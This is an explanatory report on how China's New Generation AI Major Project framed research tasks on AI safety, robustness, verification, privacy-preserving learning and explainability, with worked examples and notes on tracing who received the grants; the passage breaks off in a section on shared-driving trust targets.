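# Trustworthy, explainable and secure AI research in China's New Generation AI Major Project

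## How the Major Project sets research tasks, and where safety and trust appear in them

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Major Project is a Chinese central-government programme that funds AI research at universities, research institutes and companies. It is one of the large state research projects grouped under "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", which also include projects in fields such as brain science and quantum computing. The government sets most of the research topics. It publishes a guide, a call for proposals with a numbered list of tasks, and teams compete to carry out a task. Most tasks concern subjects such as chips, factory scheduling, translation or medical records. A minority concern the safety of AI systems, their resistance to attack, or people's ability to understand and rely on them.

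### The 2017 plan

The Major Project originated in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council (2017), China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides an English version. The plan is mainly about growth. It sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, the last of which is for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

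The State Council set up a research scheme called "1 + N". The "1" is the Major Project, which funds basic theory and technologies that many applications share. The "N" is AI work inside other state programmes, including those of the National Natural Science Foundation. The foundation later ran its own programme on explainable AI methods and issued a guide for it in 2023. The State Council made the Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部), together with other departments, responsible for the Major Project.

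In the plan, the State Council lists lost jobs, violations of privacy and strains on international norms among the risks of AI, and calls for its "safe, reliable, and controllable development". It orders work on models and tools for testing the security of AI algorithms and platforms, and wants China to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025. Explainability is one aim of the research on advanced machine learning, which should lead to systems that people can interpret and that generalise well to data unlike their training data. Evaluators are also meant to examine a system's explainability, along with its complexity, risk and uncertainty.

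The State Council did not define "controllable". In the plan, the word appears near text on supervising the whole process from algorithm design to use and holding designers accountable for their work. In Chinese technology policy, it can also mean that China controls the technology and its supply. The ministry uses it that way in 2021 Task 2.3, on a computing unit for unmanned systems.

### The vocabulary of the tasks

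The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is similarly ambiguous, covering both safety (no accidental harm) and security (protection from attack). DigiChina's translators rendered it as "safe" in the phrase about controllable development and as "security" in the heading on supervision and evaluation. Readers can therefore learn little about a task from an English title containing "AI safety" without also reading the research content.

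Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a model gave its output. Chinese uses the same word (可解释性) for explainability and interpretability. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or chosen by an attacker. An attacker may use an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make the model get it wrong, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs tried.

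"Trustworthy" (可信) is the most loosely used of these words. The draft of the 2020 guide included a task on a "robust and safe" system for shared driving by a human and a computer. The final guide changed the description to "safe and trustworthy". The ministry also added the word to the research content, but it added no target for measuring trust. The draft already required a score of 8 out of 10 in drivers' ratings of how predictable and satisfactory they found the system.

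### From draft guide to award

Experts draft a guide, and the ministry then invites comments. The comment period can be short. In a December 2019 notice, the ministry gave the public twelve days to comment by email on whether the research directions proposed for two international research cooperation programmes were reasonable and scientifically sound. It promised to study the comments and revise the guides, but said it would not reply.

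Drafts of the Major Project's guides survive on university websites, and some differ from the final texts in how they treat safety. The 2018 consultation draft had 17 tasks, and its Task 1.1, on new neural network models, included explainability but not attacks. The final version, which the ministry published as *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (the project application guide for 2018), has 16 tasks, and its Task 1.1 also covers adversarial attack and the security of neural networks. The 2020 draft listed the main task on AI safety under basic theory, as Task 1.6. The final 2020 guide lists it as Task 2.1, under shared key technologies, where applicants must contribute their own funding. There is no public information on who asked for these changes, so they may be due as much to officials or the drafting experts as to outside comments.

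The ministry's notice for the 2021 round sets out what happens once the final guide is out:

1. A team submits a preliminary proposal of about 3,000 Chinese characters. It has at least 50 days from the publication of the guide, and a recommending body, such as a provincial science department or a central ministry, must put the proposal forward.
2. A professional agency checks the paperwork and organises a first expert review, without interviews. It shortlists three to four times as many proposals as it plans to fund.
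3. Shortlisted teams have 30 days to file a full proposal. The project leader then defends it before the experts by video.
4. The agency selects projects on the strength of the experts' assessments.

Experts who helped write that year's guide may not apply. To ensure competition, the agency stops the process for a task unless more teams apply than it plans to fund, and the ministry may reissue the task later. A task in a guide is therefore evidence of what the government wanted, but not proof that anyone received money for it.

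Assessment targets (考核指标), which are often numerical, set out what a funded project must achieve. In 2018 the ministry gave each task only a short description, in most cases with a general aim, and left applicants to propose their own targets. From 2020 it wrote targets into most tasks. Task 3.3 of 2022, on foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses), also requires teams to take part in standardized tests on a platform that the Major Project designates. The results count toward the final evaluation and decisions on further funding. Neither the 2021 notice nor the guides provide for publishing the outcome of final evaluations.

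### Coverage, matching funds and rival teams

A project normally has to cover all the research content of its task and meet all of its targets. For example, a team that is good at adversarial examples cannot apply for that part of 2020 Task 2.1 and leave out formal verification. This pushes applicants to form consortia, which are usually limited to five sub-projects and ten institutions over three to five years. The ministry makes exceptions, as in 2020 Task 1.5 on machine learning theory, where young researchers could choose part of the content and set their own targets. An award under that task therefore need not involve explainability, even though the task lists it.

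Matching funds are money that applicants must add to the central grant from companies, local governments or their own budgets. At a ratio of 2:1, a project with 10 million yuan from the centre needs 20 million from elsewhere. The ministry moved the 2020 safety task out of basic theory, which required no matching funds, and put it under a 2:1 rule. This favours teams with an industrial partner, and probably also work that leads to a product.

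For many tasks, the guides give the number of projects as "one to two", which in principle means one. If the two best proposals score similarly and take clearly different technical approaches, both can start, and an assessment after the first stage determines how support continues. For 2026 Task 4.1, the programme plans for three teams from the start, in what it calls a horse race (赛马制).

### The guides, their budgets and the relevant tasks

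The guides for 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022 are publicly available, as is the programme office's guide for the first batch of 2026 projects, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*.

| Guide | Tasks | Central money (million yuan) | Matching funds to central money | Tasks on safety, explainability or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870 | None stated for basic theory; 1:1 for shared technologies; 2:1 for sensors and chips | 1.1 neural networks, including attack and explainability; 1.6 human-in-the-loop systems; 2.2 explainable reasoning across media; 2.4 collective intelligence, including its explainability |
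| 2020 | 22 | 560 | None stated for basic theory; 1:1 for chips; 2:1 for the rest | 1.1 brain-inspired networks; 1.5 machine learning theory; 2.1 AI safety theory and verification platform; 2.3 shared driving; 4.4 explainable tumour imaging |
| 2021 | 21 | 534 | None stated for basic theory; 4:1 for two farming tasks; 2:1 for the rest | 1.1 causal reasoning; 2.6 data security and privacy |
| 2022 | 16 | 472 | None for basic theory and Tasks 2.1 and 5.6; 2:1 for the rest | 1.1 young scientists' projects; 3.3 foundation models; 5.6 legislation for trustworthy AI |
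| 2026, first batch | 6 | Not stated | 4:1 for all tasks | 4.1 detecting and repairing scientific hallucinations |

The last column lists 15 of 81 tasks, though another reader might choose a different set. The word "explainable" also appears briefly in tasks on financial risk, education and game-playing systems. A stricter count would include only the four tasks whose main subject is safety, security or trust: 2020 Task 2.1, 2021 Task 2.6, 2022 Task 5.6 and 2026 Task 4.1. In the others, it is one topic among several.

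The guides do not show how much money went to this research, because the ministry states only one total for each guide, not a breakdown by task. The 2020 total averages about 25 million yuan a task, but the number of projects the ministry was ready to fund varied widely, with up to ten under Task 1.5, up to four under each of the other basic theory tasks, and one or two under each of the rest. If it had funded the maximum in basic theory and one project under every other task, there would have been 43 projects averaging 13 million yuan each.

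The one exception to the rule on budgets is 2022 Task 1.1. The ministry set aside 40 million yuan for it, to fund at most eight projects by young scientists with up to 5 million yuan each. Applicants could choose among four bottlenecks to tackle, one of which was "safe and trustworthy" AI, so the share of the budget for safety is unknown.

### The new name and the gaps in the record

The ministry issued the guides up to 2022 under the name "Science and Technology Innovation 2030". By November 2025 both the name and the issuing body had changed. *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025), from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology, attributes the new guide to the project office of a "national major science and technology project on new-generation artificial intelligence". The usual English name is now the National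 Science and Technology Major Program.

It is fairly safe to infer that this is the Major Project under a new name. The subject is the same, and the overall goal in the 2026 guide repeats the State Council's goals for 2030 from the 2017 plan almost word for word. The eligibility rules also support the inference. In 2021 and 2022 the ministry barred leaders of current projects in the national major programmes, the National Key R&D Plan and the Innovation 2030 projects from leading a new one. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), the university's summary of the latest call, lists only the major programmes and the Key R&D Plan in the corresponding rule. One would expect Innovation 2030 to be missing if the government had merged it into the major programmes.

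The guides have become harder for the public to access. The 2022 guide is marked as visible only to registered users of the national science management system, but it can be read today because a Peking University website has a copy. No guide text for 2023, 2024 or 2025 appears to be openly available. Shanghai's announcement of the first 2025 batch gives the application dates, 7 to 30 November, but no tasks. NYU Shanghai asks researchers to log in or write to its grants office for the full 2026 guide.

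The gap in the guides between 2022 and 2026 matters because large language models spread around the world in those years. It is not evidence that the programme had no safety tasks then. Even a complete set of guides might leave some tasks out. The 2026 document covers only "public projects" and requires teams to fit their results into systems run by an unnamed "responsible unit", which suggests that some of the work was assigned outside the open call.

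### Tracing who received the money

The guides list research tasks but do not name the winning applicants. Under the 2021 notice, unsuccessful applicants are told the result of the first review, but the notice does not mention a public list of awards. Outsiders have to piece the list together from two kinds of evidence.

Universities and institutes often announce an award or kick-off meeting, giving the project's title, leader and partners. A proposal must match the task it is filed under, so the project's title usually shows which task it belongs to. Announcements are also the best way to find a consortium's partners, whose own papers may never mention the lead institution.

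Papers are the other way to trace funded projects, since authors thank their funders and give grant numbers. Numbers from the Major Project's early rounds usually have AAA after the year, as in 2018AAA or 2020AAA, and later ones usually have ZD01, as in 2021ZD01. Other Innovation 2030 projects use similar numbers, often with ZD02 for brain science and ZD03 for quantum research. Authors also mislabel their grants, often as part of the National Key R&D Plan. A grant number therefore only suggests a link to the Major Project, and confirming it requires an announcement that gives the project's title.

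A confirmed match between a paper's acknowledgement and a task shows that the grant supported the people or the work. Papers commonly acknowledge several funders, and a match does not show that the task required the paper or that the project met its targets.

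## Testing, attacking and verifying AI systems

Security entered the Major Project in 2018 Task 1.1, on new neural network models, as one of six areas in which the ministry asked for new theories and methods. The other five were nonlinear mapping, networks that organise their own structure, neurons and modules that specialise, learning from few or poorly labelled examples, and explainability. The security item was 神经网络对抗和安全性, roughly "adversarial behaviour and security of neural networks". The word 对抗 literally means confrontation and can also refer to training methods in which two networks compete, but next to "security" it most likely means attacks.

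The task's goal was to free neural networks from limits such as their need for big data, and to widen the range of real problems they can solve. Security was not part of that goal. The ministry planned up to three projects and wanted each to produce a system that others could check, with a test database, a test environment and results. Every team had to do some work on attacks, but reviewers could hold a team to a robustness figure only if the team had offered one.

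### What 2020 Task 2.1 covers

Two years later the ministry gave the subject a task of its own, "AI safety theory and verification platform" (人工智能安全理论及验证平台). The ministry combined work that usually belongs to separate research communities:

- measuring trust in deep learning models and formally verifying them, to decide whether a system's internal structure matches its behaviour, which states it can reach and whether they are safe;
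- developing and verifying software that contains AI components, with a certification model based on data from the running system;
- generating tests automatically, both for testers who can see inside a model and for those who cannot;
- learning methods that come with a certificate of robustness and scale to large models, and new forms of adversarial training;
- verifying software and hardware together in safety-critical systems;
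- assessing safety over the whole life of a system, with a certification procedure.

The ministry's draft has nearly the same research content but lacks the certification procedure. The title changed from "basic theory and verification model" to "theory and verification platform", and the targets also shifted toward a platform.

| Target in the final guide | In the draft | What the wording leaves open |
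|---|---|---|
| A theory of autonomous defence for large AI systems | Same | What would count as such a theory |
| At least three automated attack-and-defence techniques that recognise malicious attacks | Same | Which attacks, and how many a defence must stop |
| Structural safety measurement and formal verification for at least three common deep learning models and one common development framework, at a million parameters or more | Same, without the framework | Which property, for how many inputs, in how much time |
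| Defence and performance tests for networks with parameters on the order of 100 million, in near real time | A platform for the same purpose | The response time in seconds |
| Joint hardware and software verification in at least three hardware environments | Same, with FPGA, GPU and ARM as examples | Whether three similar chips are enough |
| One attack-and-defence platform for simulated contests | Absent | How many kinds of attack |

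A team that followed the draft's examples would have had to deal with three very different kinds of hardware: FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can rearrange), GPUs (the graphics processors on which most neural networks run) and ARM processors (the design used in most phones). The final text is looser, perhaps to allow specialised AI chips.

The additions fit the task's move out of basic theory, because a company could use a framework, a platform and a certification procedure. But the certification procedure has no target of its own, so a project could meet every listed target without producing a procedure that a regulator or buyer would accept.

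### Attack and defence in one formula

The usual way to make a model more robust is to attack it during training. Adversarial training does this by solving a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, y is its correct label, f is the model with parameters θ, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part searches for the change δ, no larger than r, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce the average loss on these altered inputs. Training alternates between the two. The search commonly uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps that raise the loss and brings δ back within the limit r whenever a step exceeds it.

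*A survey on adversarial training for robust learning* (2023) describes adversarial training as attack and defence within one framework, and classes it as heuristic, meaning it works in practice but has no guarantee. Ren, Zheng and colleagues also classed it as heuristic in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2020), and called it the most successful defence of that kind at the time. The PGD version had reached the best accuracy against a wide range of attacks on standard benchmarks, including MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

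Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness because of its inner maximum, the search for the most damaging change to an input. For a deep network, the search finds a damaging change, but seldom one that is provably the worst. The training loss can therefore be low even when a stronger attack would still work. This matters for the target of three attack-and-defence techniques, because a team that tests its defences only against the attacks it trained on will overestimate them. A fair test needs attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. The contest platform in the final guide could host such attackers, but the ministry did not require anyone from outside the project to take part.

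### Proving robustness

Formal verification removes the dependence on a particular attack. For a given input x with correct class y, the verifier has to prove that

$$f_y(x') > f_j(x') \quad \text{for every class } j\neq y \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le r$$

where f_y is the model's score for class y. A single counterexample refutes the statement.

A toy network shows why verification is hard. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick method bounds each neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that the output is at most 2. The statement is true, but the method fails to prove it because it doesn't account for the two neurons never both being positive. If the verifier instead treats x ≥ 0 and x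 < 0 as separate cases, one neuron is zero in each case, so the output is at most 1, which proves the statement.

Many verifiers for real networks combine these two steps by computing rough bounds, then splitting the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose. Each neuron that could be on or off doubles the possible number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce more than a thousand trillion cases.

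The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Since 2022, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has included problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, far more than the million in Task 2.1. But these problems concern small, pixel-level changes to photographs. Small changes leave few neurons undecided, so a large network can be easier to verify than a small one that faces larger changes.

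A team could therefore meet the million-parameter target with a tiny distance r and a few inputs, or fail it while doing much harder work. To make the target testable, the ministry would have needed to specify the network, the property, r, the set of inputs and the time limit, and then ask what share of cases the tool proved, refuted and left undecided. VNN-COMP works roughly this way. Its organisers give all tools the same problems and a time limit, and deduct points for wrong answers.

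The ministry set the model size for testing a hundred times higher than for proof, evidently because it knew that proof is harder. Even the higher figure is now dated, since GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Size is also only part of the problem with such models. A small difference between two photographs has a fairly clear meaning and does not change the right label, but there is no equally simple way to measure the difference between two requests to a chatbot, and a request often has no single correct answer.

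### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing offers a certificate without any analysis of the network's interior, which makes it a natural candidate for the scalable certified learning in Task 2.1. Take any classifier, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, and answer with the class that comes up most often. If the top class has a probability of at least p_A under this noise, and every other class at most p_B, the answer cannot change within the radius

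$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is Euclidean: square all the changes, add them and take the square root. The result holds because a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the top class must keep its lead, however the classifier behaves in between.

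With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the noise σ is 0.5 and the top-class probability p_A is at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers an attacker who changes a single number by 0.64 or all of them by about 0.0017, which is less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A change across the whole picture can easily fall outside this radius and still be too faint to notice.

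The certificate has other gaps. It shows that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original. It covers a rotated sign, fog or tampered training data only if the resulting change lies within the radius.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. The user can only estimate p_A from samples and has to accept a small chance that the certificate is false. Even if the network puts 100,000 out of 100,000 noisy copies in the same class, the user can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 1.9 when σ = 0.5. Running a network 100,000 times for one image is hard to reconcile with the ministry's "near real time", though a prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. More noise would raise the cap, but it also hides more of the picture and usually lowers accuracy.

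### Testing the program, the chip and the system in use

Where proof is out of reach, Task 2.1 falls back on software testing. A white-box tester can see a model's parameters and internal signals, while a black-box tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. The ministry named three techniques for use across these settings:

- In differential testing (差分测试), the tester feeds the same input to several systems that should agree and examines the cases where they differ. This saves people from labelling every test by hand, but misses any error that all the systems share.
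- In mutation testing (变异测试), the tester makes small deliberate faults in a program or model and checks whether the test set catches them. The method measures the quality of the tests more than that of the model.
- In dynamic symbolic execution (动态符号执行), a tool runs the program, records the conditions that sent it down one path and solves for an input that would send it down another. In a neural network, the on-off pattern of the neurons can play the part of the path, and the number of paths explodes for the same reason as in verification.

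None of this provides a measure of trust, which the ministry requested first but did not define. The closest target is the "structural safety measurement" of three model types, but the ministry did not specify a unit for it. One candidate would be neuron coverage, the share of a model's neurons that a set of tests activates. It is easy to compute, but tests can activate every neuron in a model that still gives wrong answers.

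A proof about a network may not hold on real hardware, because proofs often assume exact arithmetic. Chips round numbers, add them in different orders and may store parameters with only eight bits to save memory. If the network's top answer scores only slightly above the others in the proof, a different answer could score highest on the device. To meet the three-environment target convincingly, researchers would therefore need to repeat the same checks on each chip after compressing the network, not just show that the software runs there.

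An update to a model can invalidate its earlier test results, and users may enter inputs that the developers never tried. The ministry's plan to draw certification data from running systems therefore makes sense. However, the ministry did not set a target for how often to repeat an assessment or what should trigger a new one.

The final guide makes a smaller addition of the same kind to the draft in Task 2.4, on groups of unmanned vehicles that coordinate themselves. The ministry added at least three kinds of safety test for that coordination but did not describe any of them.

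### Learning from private data

In 2021, under Task 2.6, "machine learning technology under data security and privacy protection", the ministry wanted many devices to train a model together without sharing their users' information, and wanted the resulting model to withstand attacks on data.

The basic method is federated learning. A server sends the current model to the devices, each device improves it on its own data, and the server averages the results:

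$$w_{\text{new}}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k$$

Here w_k is the set of parameters from device k, n_k is the number of examples on that device, and n is the total across all devices. The raw data stay on the devices, but the parameters depend on the data and can still reveal some of them, so the task adds further layers of protection.

Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Combining the encrypted forms of a and b gives the encrypted form of a + b, so the server can add up the devices' contributions and a separate key holder can decrypt only the total. The ministry also listed semi-homomorphic encryption, which typically supports just one operation, such as addition. Addition is enough to compute an average, and this kind of scheme needs much less computation than one that supports arbitrary calculations. Multi-party computation, also in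 the task, achieves something similar by splitting each secret among several parties, none of whom can reconstruct it alone.

Encryption hides the inputs, but the finished model may still reveal something about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this. A randomised training method M satisfies it if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible results,

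$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

When δ is zero and ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. (The δ here is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the δ in adversarial training.) Developers usually reach the guarantee by capping each person's contribution and adding noise, which reduces accuracy. The ministry set no value for ε or δ, so two projects could both report differential privacy and give their users very different levels of protection.

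The task also covers adversarial examples, network attacks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts some of the training examples or the contributions from some devices. Taking a plain average of the contributions is vulnerable to poisoning because one extreme value can shift the average a long way. Using the median instead, or discarding the most extreme contributions, helps as long as most devices have not been compromised.

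A server has to inspect contributions to find suspicious ones, which the encryption is meant to prevent. Researchers can work around this, for example by having devices prove that their contributions are within a permitted size without revealing them, but this adds computation on every device. The ministry placed both requirements in one task, which is a good reason to fund them together, but the corresponding target is only "good resistance to attack".

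The firmer targets concern engineering. Teams had to support at least four mainstream development frameworks, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore, and optimise their methods for services that span two or more settings. Computing and communication had to be efficient enough to meet "actual needs" at a scale of a million devices, and teams had to demonstrate this in use.

Supporting a million devices is demanding if they all take part at once. A model with a million parameters, stored in the usual 32 bits each, takes up four megabytes, so one round of contributions from a million devices would total four terabytes before encryption, which can increase the volume many times over. Developers normally avoid this by choosing a small sample of devices for each round. The target does not specify whether a sample would be enough, or whether the devices may be simulated. Task 2.8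 of the same year, on distributed learning, has a similar figure of several hundred thousand to a million connected nodes, so the ministry may have wanted systems from the two tasks to work at the same scale.

### Award holders and results

The winners of these three tasks are hard to identify. Grant number 2020AAA0107700 may belong to 2020 Task 2.1, but this is unconfirmed, so papers that list the number are weak evidence of what the task produced.

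The clearest public evidence of related work concerns AIcert, a platform for assessing the security of AI systems. Zhejiang University (2024) credits the Major Project, among several national and provincial funding sources, with supporting the platform, but the public evidence does not link it to a particular task within the Major Project. Ren Kui, the dean of the university's computer science college and an author of the 2020 survey on attacks and defences, led AIcert's development. According to the Blockchain and Data Security Research Institute in Hangzhou, which the university runs with the local government, AIcert assesses data quality, verifies the security of algorithms, tests models and measures the security of development frameworks.

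That list overlaps a good deal with Task 2.1, but another task may have funded the work, or several may have funded parts of it. The university's cybersecurity centre says that Wang Zhibo led a sub-project of the Major Project and that Qin Zhan led a sub-project of an Innovation 2030 major project, but it does not give the title of either. In both cases, the lead institution may have been elsewhere. The centre also says that Qin's results were used in a Huawei platform for checking network security and in an AI security testing platform for Hangzhou's city management system. It credits these uses to his research as a whole, which includes more than ten projects for companies.

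By August 2024 Ren was leading a new project on testing the safety of large models, this time under Hangzhou's municipal research plan. It covers the models' data, the software frameworks around them and the content they generate, with trials in finance. The Hangzhou institute justified the project by saying that China lacked automated ways to test large models. The ministry had asked for automated testing in 2020, but for smaller and older types of networks than the field was using by 2024.

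## Explainable models, trustworthy applications and reliable scientific AI

Even if a model withstands every attack in a test, its users may not know why it reached its answer. The ministry treated explainability as a problem for machine learning theory in some tasks, and in others as a condition for using AI in hospitals and schools or a way to make large models more trustworthy.

### Explainability as theory

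The ministry listed explainable learning methods in 2020 Task 1.5 among many other topics, from learning with few examples to quantum machine learning. It wanted each project to produce a system that others could check, along with open data, models and code, but it set no measure of explainability.

"Explainability" has a different sense in 2020 Task 1.2, which covers networks that imitate the electrical pulses of nerve cells. The ministry wanted "biological explainability" (生物可解释性), which seems to mean that the model's parts should correspond to processes in real nervous systems. A model could meet that condition and still be opaque to its users.

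In Task 1.1 of 2021, the ministry required teams to find causal relations in data, use them in decisions and stop models from relying on spurious correlations (伪关联), which are patterns that hold in the training data although neither thing causes the other. The ministry expected this to improve safety, robustness and explainability together.

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the image. A model trained on these images can learn to predict pneumonia from the mark. It will do well at that hospital but badly at one that uses the portable machine for every patient. An attacker could change the diagnosis by adding the mark, and an accurate explanation of the model's answer would point to the mark, which has no medical significance. A model that relied on signs in the lungs would avoid these problems.

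The basic tool for separating a causal effect from a correlation is the adjustment formula:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z)$$

Here X is an action, Y is an outcome, and z is a third factor that influences both. The notation do(X) means making X happen for everyone, rather than observing the cases where it happens.

Take a drug that doctors give mostly to patients with mild disease. Among those who take it, 90% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe ones recover. Half of all patients have mild disease, but among those who take the drug the share is 90%. The observed recovery rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If every patient took the drug, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The gap comes entirely from the choice of patients. (Neither figure shows that the drug works. For that, a researcher has to repeat the calculation for patients who do not take it.)

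The same example shows why causal models might work better under new conditions. At a hospital where 80% of patients have severe disease, giving everyone the drug would result in a recovery rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. A model that has learned only that 84% of people on the drug recover would predict twice the true rate, while one that has learned the separate rates for mild and severe disease would need only the new mix of patients to predict it correctly.

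The formula works only if z includes every common cause of X and Y, and it is rarely possible to tell from the data alone whether one is missing. With images and text, the model also has to learn z from the raw data before it can adjust for it. In an image, for example, it must first learn a concept like "portable machine" from the pixels.

The task also covers counterfactual reasoning, such as whether a patient who recovered with the drug would have recovered without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so answering this question requires stronger assumptions than estimating the average in the formula. It is easier to find out why a model made a decision, because a researcher can change the input and run the model again.

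A group of US institutions had similar hopes for causal methods, planning to use them to build systems that communicate better with people and react better to unforeseen circumstances, according to Columbia Engineering's *Team Led by Elias Bareinboim Wins $5M NSF Grant* (2023).

The ministry wanted an open-source framework that combines causal discovery, transfer to new conditions, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and counterfactual reasoning, with tests in at least three large-scale settings. It also wanted the released software to have some influence, as shown by downloads and registered users, but these are weak evidence that a causal method gives correct answers. The ministry did not say how much generalisation or explainability had to improve.

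### A causal research project in Guangzhou

The ministry planned up to four projects under this task, and Ruichu Cai, a computer scientist at Guangdong University of Technology, very probably led one of them. His grant, 2021ZD0111500, ran from January 2022 to December 2025 under the title "Research on Causal Inference and Decision Theories", which is almost the title of the task. He lists it under the National Key R&D Program, a common mislabelling. According to the university's profile of him, *Ruichu Cai*, his laboratory has undertaken one "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" project within Innovation 2030.

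Cai's group had 16 papers accepted at the 2024 editions of four large AI conferences: eight at AAAI, four at ICML and two each at IJCAI and NeurIPS. They cannot all be credited to the project, because some are on other subjects and the group also received funding for causal research from the National Natural Science Foundation, Huawei and the ride-hailing company Didi during part of the grant period. The same is true of the more than 200 papers and the uses at Huawei, Tencent and other companies that Guangdong University of Technology credits to the whole laboratory.

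The subjects do fit the task well. Much of the work concerns causal discovery, which is difficult because a correlation between two variables looks the same whichever is the cause. Cai and his colleagues have used higher-order cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution beyond its average and spread. These are all zero for a bell curve, so the methods need data that don't follow one. Papers at ICML 2023 and AAAI 2024 applied them to systems with hidden variables, which is directly relevant to the missing common causes that undermine the adjustment formula.

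Another paper by the group explains a model's output in terms of necessary and sufficient features. A feature is necessary if changing it would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it would preserve the output while other features vary. The group also published a causal method for making adversarial examples. Causal knowledge helps because real features depend on one another. For example, an attacker who changes the income on a loan application also changes the debt-to-income ratio, and a bank might notice if the two did not match.

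Cai links to causal-learn, an open-source Python package for causal discovery, on his website, but he does not credit the grant for it. Even if the grant paid for some of the package, causal discovery is only one part of the framework the ministry wanted.

### Explanations for doctors and teachers

In 2020 Task 4.4, on tumour imaging, the ministry wanted a system that combines different kinds of scan and explains its suggestions for diagnosis and treatment in a form that fits doctors' habits. The system should also estimate its own uncertainty, so that doctors and the machine can divide the work sensibly. Teams had to test it in at least five top-tier hospitals, on at least 3,000 cases of each disease, with two or more types of scan per case.

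The ministry requires a system whose suggestions doctors adopt more than 90% of the time. This is a sensible but limited test of usefulness, since doctors will ignore a system they don't understand. But the ministry set no figure for accuracy. If the system is right in 85 cases out of 100 and doctors follow it in more than 90, they must be accepting wrong advice in more than five. A persuasive explanation could lead them to accept even more.

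The ministry required a pathology result for every case as the "gold standard", so a team could use the trial data for a better measure: how often doctors followed correct suggestions and, separately, how often they followed incorrect ones. A good explanation should lead doctors to follow more of the correct suggestions and fewer of the incorrect ones.

The ministry came closer to testing the explanations themselves in 2022 Task 1.2, on models of how pupils think and feel as they learn. Its draft had "explainable" in the title and required at least 85% accuracy in assessing and predicting learning results. The final guide dropped both but added a method for judging whether explanations are reasonable and effective, and tools for evaluating the explanatory information a model produces. Teams had to study at least three typical problems, each for at least a year.

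The change made explainability easier to test and prediction harder to test. It also left out an important quality, whether the explanation matches what the model did. A model might conclude from a dark classroom camera image that a pupil has lost interest, while its explanation cites how often the pupil looked away. A teacher could find that explanation reasonable and even helpful. A tester could expose the mismatch by brightening the image without changing where the pupil looks, then checking whether the conclusion changes.

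### A 20% gain in the trustworthiness of large models

Foundation models are harder to explain and test because nobody can list in advance what people will ask of them. In 2022 Task 3.3, the ministry wanted to make these models explainable through a "cognitive architecture", a design modelled on functions of the mind such as memory and reasoning, and expected this to make them much more trustworthy. The target is a statistically significant 20% rise in trustworthiness after a team adds knowledge to the model, a figure that was not in the draft.

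The ministry did not define the quantity that has to rise. It might be the share of factual questions that a model answers correctly, in which case a relative gain of 20% would take a model from 60% to 72%. If each version answers a separate set of 100 questions, two equally good versions would differ by at least 12 percentage points about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With 1,000 questions each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a gap that large. But a significance test can establish only that the score has changed, and a model could score higher because it knows more facts without being any better at admitting what it does not know.

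The tests on the Major Project's designated platform could partly make up for this, since all teams face the same public standard. However, the ministry let applicants address only part of the content and its matching targets, so some of the up to eight one-year projects may have dealt only with compression or faster training.

It is hard to tell who received this money. The ministry required teams to release their methods under a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, so the released code may be the best way to identify the recipients, if developers name the grant in it.

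### When users' trust is the target

In 2020 Task 2.3, on shared driving, the ministry listed several objective measures, including how accurately the system recognises the driver's state and how fast it reassigns control in an emergency, but left teams to propose the values. The only performance figure it set was the score of 8 out of 10 in the drivers' own ratings.

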